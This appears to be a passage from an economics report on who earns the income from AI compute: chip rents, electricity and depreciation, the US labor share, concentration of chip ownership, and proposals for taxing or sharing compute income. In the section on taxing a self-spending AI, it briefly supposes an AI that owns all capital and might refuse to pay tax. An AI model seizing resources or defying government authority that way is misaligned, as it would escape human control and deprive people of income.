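Electricity is currently a small part of what customers pay for compute. By SemiAnalysis' figures, a 50-megawatt cluster runs about 24,000 of Nvidia's recent GB300 chips, or roughly 2.1 kilowatts per chip. At an illustrative 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for each chip costs about 21 cents an hour. The implied rent on a B300, the chip inside those systems, was $10.85 an hour in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At these prices, electricity is about 2 percent of the rent.

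If the rent fell by 90 percent and electricity stayed at 10 cents, the same 21 cents would make up 19 percent of the lower rent. The owners of fuel and power sites may therefore gain importance once chips stop being scarce. Buyers already consider power use. In Luduvice and Pinheiro's price regression, a chip that draws 10 percent more power sells for about 6 percent less at the same speed and memory, although the estimate is imprecise.

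Power can also be hard to get even when electricity bills are low. A finished data center without a grid connection earns nothing, so its owner would pay far more than 10 cents to get connected. SemiAnalysis lists gas turbines among the products that surging AI demand has made more expensive. The rent from scarce power goes to turbine makers and to owners of sites that already have it.

### Gross and net income from compute

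Part of the rent on a chip only makes up for the chip's loss of value. In the standard formula, which Bontadini and colleagues apply to AI, the rent that just covers an owner's costs is

rent = P × (i + d + f)

where P is the chip's price, i the return investors require, d the rate of depreciation and f the rate at which the price of equivalent new chips falls. Only i × P is net income.

The Cleveland model implies a required return of about 5 percent before tax and holds chip prices constant. With depreciation of 15.6 percent a year, $100 of AI capital has to earn about $21 a year, of which $5 is left after depreciation. AI's share of output therefore falls from 1.3 percent to about 0.3 percent after depreciation. Structures depreciate by only 2.8 percent a year, so $100 of them has to earn about $8 to yield the same $5.

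Falling chip prices widen the gap between what a chip earns and what its owner keeps. If equivalent new chips also get 27 percent cheaper each year, a $100 chip is worth about $62 a year later (0.844 × 0.73 × 100), and its owner has to earn more than $43 from it to keep $5 after covering the loss in value. This calculation overstates the loss if the 15.6 percent depreciation rate already includes some obsolescence.

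The main uncertainty is a chip's service life, because the longer a chip stays in demand, the more of its rent is net income. Financial analysts used to criticize cloud companies for spreading the cost of chips over six years, according to SemiAnalysis, but customers have since renewed some H100 contracts through 2028.

The distinction between gross and net income also affects the growth models. Restrepo's 50 percent ceiling on labor's share applies to gross income in a world whose computers match all human brains. If three quarters of compute's income went to replacing chips, net income would be 62.5 percent of gross, and labor could receive up to 80 percent of it.

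### The US labor share

If income shifts from workers to compute, labor's share of output should eventually fall. In the US nonfarm business sector, the official share was 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025 and 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026. The U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series shows a fall of 1.6 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which implies a share of about 52.9 percent if the Bureau has not revised the 2025 figure. Because revisions are routine, a difference of a tenth of a point between two quarters is not meaningful.

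The decline in labor's share began long before current AI systems existed, so AI is not an obvious cause. Joel Prakken, a former chief US economist of S&P Global, writes in Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that labor's share fell from 69 to 61 percent between 2000 and 2022. By his measure, it did not fall further between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and the first quarter of 2026.

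Prakken's measure of the labor share excludes indirect taxes, such as customs duties, from output, while the official measure includes them. Suppose workers receive $60 and owners $40, so labor's share is 60 percent. A new tariff then adds $2 to output at market prices, and the government collects the $2. Labor's official share drops to 58.8 percent (60 / 102), although workers and owners divide their income as before. US customs revenue has surged recently, so Prakken's correction is important for this period. It does not explain the long decline before 2022. Prakken considers early automation a plausible cause of that decline but does not test it.

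He regards a falling labor share as the surest sign that firms are adopting AI agents, because he takes agents to be near-perfect substitutes for some workers. It is a less reliable sign if the elasticity of substitution is below one, since firms could then use far more AI while its share of income stayed flat or shrank. A stable labor share through early 2026 therefore rules out a large shift of income to AI so far, but it does not show that firms use little AI. It is even weaker evidence about an economy where machines can do every job.

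Industry figures are even harder to interpret, because national accounts have no separate category for AI. When a law firm pays $1 million for AI services over the internet, statisticians usually record the payment as a running cost, like stationery. The income from the chips is recorded at the cloud company, and the law firm appears to use no AI capital. Bontadini and colleagues show that these errors roughly cancel in national totals, but make AI look more concentrated in the technology industry than it is. The totals are also distorted if cloud companies earn scarcity rents, because capital's measured share of income can then rise without any increase in capital.

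## Who owns compute, and how its income could be taxed or shared

US data show no large shift of income from labor to compute so far. If such a shift occurs, its effect on a household will depend on what the household owns. Suppose automation triples total income while labor's share falls from 60 to 10 percent. Workers as a group would earn half as much as before (0.1 × 3 = 0.3 of the original total, down from 0.6), while owners would earn almost seven times as much (0.9 × 3 = 2.7, up from 0.4).

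### Who holds the chips

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about 25 percent, mostly in chips of its own design. That share is equivalent to around 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, which implies a world total near 20 million.

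Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of global compute, not counting smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would raise the Chinese share to roughly 8 percent. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, by location rather than ownership, 72 percent of global compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China.

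The best-known AI developers own few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips at the end of 2025, about 9 percent of the world total, and renting almost all of that capacity. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, which means that much of what its customers pay goes to cloud companies.

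Those companies don't keep all of it either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies without strict legal criteria, and some of the data centers belong partly to outside investors or serve as collateral for loans. The 71 percent is therefore a better measure of who controls compute than of who receives the income from it. Millions of people also own shares in the five companies, directly or through pension funds, so who receives the income from the chips depends on who holds the shares.

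### Inequality without wages

*Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that under full automation almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when it arrived, or to their heirs. The argument builds on the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely because the rich save more and earn higher returns.

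Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past because, as long as machines need workers, heavy saving by the rich lowers the return on capital and raises wages. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital is not a close substitute for labor, at least in the United States. They argue that once robots and computers can do every job, additional machines will stay useful as their number grows, and capital's share of income will rise toward 100 percent.

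Income would then become at least as unequal as wealth. The usual measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Even 0.75 may be too low for an automated economy, because the poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, and ordinary houses are not used to produce compute. The coefficient for publicly traded shares is above 0.9, and 42 percent of Americans owned none in 2022. Trammell and Patel use 0.95 to illustrate where income inequality could settle. The highest national figure on record for income is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

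It would settle there only if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. If two families start with equal fortunes and earn 10 percent a year, but one reinvests 90 percent of its income and the other 60 percent, the first is four times as rich after 50 years. The rich may also earn higher returns, since many fast-growing companies are closed to small investors. Privately held firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent.

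That last point applies better to AI developers than to compute. The five companies that hold most of the chips are all publicly traded, so anyone with savings can buy shares. The harder problem is having savings. Today a young person with no wealth can save from wages. Without wages, a child's prospects depend on how much the parents own and how much of it they pass on, and a family that spends its fortune has no way to earn it back.

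Trammell and Patel conclude that only a highly progressive tax on capital, or on the income from it, could stop inequality from becoming extreme. They want the tax to be global because capital can move between countries more easily than workers can, and faster growth makes this easier still. Suppose two countries start with equal amounts of capital, and investors send all new investment to the one with lower taxes. That country would have twice as much capital as the other after about a decade if the return is 5 percent, but after a year if it is 100 percent. Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances most heavily because this should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would, since people seem to care less about what they leave behind than about what they will spend themselves.

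They concede that the tax would be costly. In an economy that grows by building more machines, a lower saving rate reduces the growth rate. If machines return 20 percent a year and owners reinvest 90 percent of that, the stock of machines grows 27-fold in 20 years. If a tax takes a quarter of the return and the recipients spend the revenue, the stock grows less than 13-fold.

If the tax comes too early, while workers still need machines to be productive, it also lowers wages by reducing investment, so part of the burden falls on the people it is supposed to help. This doesn't happen in Restrepo's economy, where wages don't depend on the amount of compute. The case for the tax is also weaker if some important goods still need workers, because labor's share of income could then rise, as Trammell and Patel accept.

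### Taxing consumption first

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, prefer a tax on consumption as long as people do the consuming. They divide the future into two stages. In the first, labor loses its importance, but people still consume most of what the economy produces. In the second, autonomous AGI systems produce most of the output and use a growing share of it for their own purposes. Korinek was on Anthropic's advisory council when the paper appeared.

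Taxes on wages fail in the first stage. In their model, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is

maximum revenue = s / (1 + εs)

where s is labor's share of income and ε measures how strongly working hours respond to take-home pay. With ε at 0.5, the limit is 46 percent of output when labor's share is 60 percent, but under 10 percent when labor's share is 10 percent. US taxes of all kinds currently raise about 25 percent of GDP. Once labor's share fell below 29 percent, no tax on wages could raise that much.

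A consumption tax applies to spending from every source of income, including dividends and land rents. It also leaves the reward for saving unchanged if the rate stays constant. Suppose someone has $100, can earn 10 percent on it, and pays a 25 percent tax on purchases. The money buys $80 worth of goods now or $88 worth next year, so waiting still brings 10 percent more. A 50 percent tax on capital income would cut that reward to 5 percent. Korinek and Lockwood calculate that replacing all US taxes with a proportional consumption tax would require a rate of about 37.5 percent.

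If nobody works, a consumption tax whose revenue is paid out equally to everyone could in theory make consumption almost equal without reducing investment. But the rate would have to be enormous, and people would start evading the tax or producing untaxed goods and services at home long before it got that high. Korinek and Lockwood therefore allow some tax on ordinary capital income when consumption taxes reach their practical limit.

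Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax is efficient in such an economy, but object that it does not stop ownership from concentrating. A billionaire who reinvests everything pays nothing until he spends, and meanwhile controls more and more machines. People who worry about the political power of owners therefore have a reason to tax capital even though doing so is less efficient, though anyone who cares mainly about living standards has good reason to start by taxing consumption.

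### Tokens and chips

A token tax on consumers is a sales tax on AI services, because AI companies often charge by the token, a small piece of text that a language model reads or writes. A compute tax instead falls on whoever owns the chips, whatever they use them for.

Korinek and Lockwood would tax only final use in the first stage, because a tax on business inputs leads firms to produce wastefully. Suppose a firm can process its invoices with $100 of AI or with $110 of clerical work and older software. A 20 percent tax raises the price of AI to $120, so the firm switches to the older method. It uses an extra $10 of resources, and the government collects nothing. A value-added tax avoids this by letting businesses reclaim the tax on what they buy. Governments could extend their existing value-added taxes to AI services.

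The two taxes also differ in which countries can use them. A government can tax its residents' chatbot subscriptions wherever the chips are, but it can tax chips only if they are on its territory or belong to its companies. Because 72 percent of compute is in one country, a compute tax would raise little revenue for most governments.

Korinek and Lockwood mention one argument for taxing machines before labor loses most of its value. If redistribution is difficult, a tax on technology that replaces workers could push inventors toward tools that help workers instead. The argument no longer applies after that point because there is little labor value left to protect.

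### Why land is easier to tax than compute

A tax on a fixed factor does not reduce its supply. If a plot of land earns $1,000 a year in rent and the government takes half, the amount of land stays the same, and tenants will pay no more than before. The owner bears the whole tax, and the plot's sale price falls.

Compute is different because someone has to decide to build it. By the Cleveland Fed's estimates, $100 of AI capital has to earn about $21 a year to leave its owner $5 after depreciation. If the government takes half of that $5, investors put their money elsewhere until chips become scarce enough to earn about $26. The economy then has fewer chips, and users pay roughly a quarter more for compute.

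Korinek and Lockwood recommend taxing rents heavily, whether they come from land, radio spectrum, mineral deposits or monopoly power. But rents are hard to distinguish from rewards for past investment. Owners of H100 chips have earned unexpectedly high rents since late 2025, and a surprise tax on those rents would not reduce the number of existing chips. However, investors who expected the same tax in the next shortage would build less and make that shortage worse. If a government can't separate rents from returns on investment, as with a data center and the land under it, Korinek and Lockwood find that the best single tax rate is higher than the best rate for capital alone, but still limited by the damage to investment.

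Trammell and Patel doubt that taxing land and minerals could finance much redistribution, because a tax cannot exceed the income it falls on and natural resources receive no more than about 5 percent of world income. That share could grow. In Korinek and Suh's model of an economy with land, if the elasticity of substitution is low, fixed factors would receive more than half of all income as machines multiply, and taxing them could then pay for an entire government.

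### Taxing an AI that spends for itself

A consumption tax leaves most of the economy untaxed in Korinek and Lockwood's second stage. They imagine an AI that owns all capital, spends part of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. People receive only what the government collects in taxes. A similar situation could arise if a few human owners had more than they wanted to consume and reinvested the surplus.

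They compare the government's problem to harvesting a growing tree. Let K be the AI's capital and G the factor by which it would multiply each year without tax, after the AI's own spending. With a tax rate τ,

human consumption = τGK

next year's capital = (1 − τ)GK

A higher rate gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. Korinek and Lockwood find that the best constant rate is

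τ = 1 − β

where β, the human discount factor, is the weight people give to the next period's well-being compared with this period's. If β is 0.97, the rate is 3 percent per period. They use 4 percent as their own benchmark, from a β of 0.96.

The 3 percent tax applies to the capital itself as well as the year's income, so it takes a larger share of income than the rate suggests. If G is 1.2, capital grows 20 percent a year before tax, and the tax takes 3.6 percent of the stock held at the start of each year, or 18 percent of that growth. A 6 percent tax would double human consumption in the first year, but after about 22 years people would consume less than under the 3 percent tax.

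This simple answer depends on the strong assumptions that output is proportional to capital and that both people and the AI value spending logarithmically, so a 10 percent increase in spending is worth the same to them at any level. As a result, the AI's spending share does not react to the tax, and the growth rate drops out of the formula. If people are less willing to postpone consumption, the growth rate matters again. Korinek and Lockwood give an example with β at 0.96 and G at 1.2 in which the best rate rises from 4 to about 11 percent. They also assume that the government can collect the tax. An AI that owned every factory and power plant might be able to refuse to pay, whatever the rate.

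### A tax on AI capital in numbers

Luduvice and Pinheiro simulate a tax on AI capital in today's US economy, where AI capital receives only 1.3 percent of output. They raise the tax on AI income after depreciation from the 27 percent that applies to all capital and divide the extra revenue equally among everyone. Revenue peaks at a tax rate of about 92 percent. At that rate, the payment per person rises only from 2.9 to 3.4 percent of an average worker's income, or by roughly $300 a year.

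At that rate, $100 of AI capital would have to earn about $61 a year instead of $21 to give investors the same return after tax. Firms would respond by using less of it, shrinking the stock by 63 percent.

Luduvice and Pinheiro then combine the tax with a permanent halving of AI prices. A final experiment gives everyone about $12,000 a year, which requires an 84 percent tax on AI income and a rise in the consumption tax from 6.4 to 28 percent. The table shows percentage changes from today's economy. The welfare columns show the permanent change in consumption that would help or hurt each group as much as the scenario does.

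| Experiment | AI capital | Output | Low-skill workers | High-skill workers | Business owners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92% AI tax | −63 | −1.8 | +0.4 | −2.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| AI price halves, no new tax | +89 | +1.0 | +0.2 | +1.5 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| AI price halves, 92% AI tax | −31 | −0.9 | +1.1 | −0.4 | −0.7 | +0.4 |
| AI price halves, $12,000 payment | +1 | −5.2 | +3.7 | −4.6 | −8.2 | −0.1 |

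Low-skill workers gain in every case, and the $12,000 payment helps them most. High-skill workers lose from each tax because they receive part of the capital income and because their work is less valuable when there is less AI.

Luduvice and Pinheiro say the third experiment makes the average person better off, but the second row shows that all of this gain comes from cheaper AI. Once the price of AI has halved, adding the tax lowers the average gain from 0.6 to 0.4 percent, although it still shifts income toward low-skill workers. Consumption taxes would also fund most of the $12,000 payment, because AI is too small a tax base to pay for it.

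These results are weak evidence about the revenue available after AGI, when compute could account for a far larger share of income. Investment would probably still react strongly to a tax, because chips wear out quickly and owners can stop replacing them.

### Sharing ownership instead

Governments could also acquire part of the capital and distribute its income. Korinek and Lockwood favor using a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, to buy shares in AI companies before labor's share of income falls. The fund earns the same returns as other shareholders, so it doesn't discourage investment the way a tax on profits does. It also works as insurance, paying little if AI falls short of expectations and a lot if AI displaces workers and wage tax revenue collapses.

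The fund still needs money to buy the shares. At a 5 percent return, paying each person $12,000 a year requires $240,000 of assets per person. The fund would also gain less if it bought after share prices had risen to reflect AGI. Even so, buying foreign shares may be the most practical way for countries with few chips to get some of the income from compute.

Universal Basic Capital would give shares directly to individuals. This would spread control as well as income, but people could sell their shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that without other redistribution, governments might have to limit how fast people spend their assets, since anyone who ran out could not go back to work.

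A windfall clause is a voluntary promise by an AI company to share exceptionally high profits. It requires no public money up front, but it covers only the profits of the company that signs. If that company rents its chips, the rent it pays to cloud companies is not covered. A clause signed by OpenAI alone could therefore miss most of the income from compute.

Restrepo suggests treating compute as a public resource. His model shows why ownership would matter, but it does not establish that public ownership would work better. The model assumes that compute keeps growing whoever owns it, so within the model, taking compute's income does no more harm than taxing land. In practice, a government that owned the chips would have to pay for new ones, choose which to build and decide who may use them. Trammell and Patel see an efficiency argument for state ownership of all capital, because large pools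 of capital earn higher returns, but they would keep ownership private so that economic power stays dispersed.
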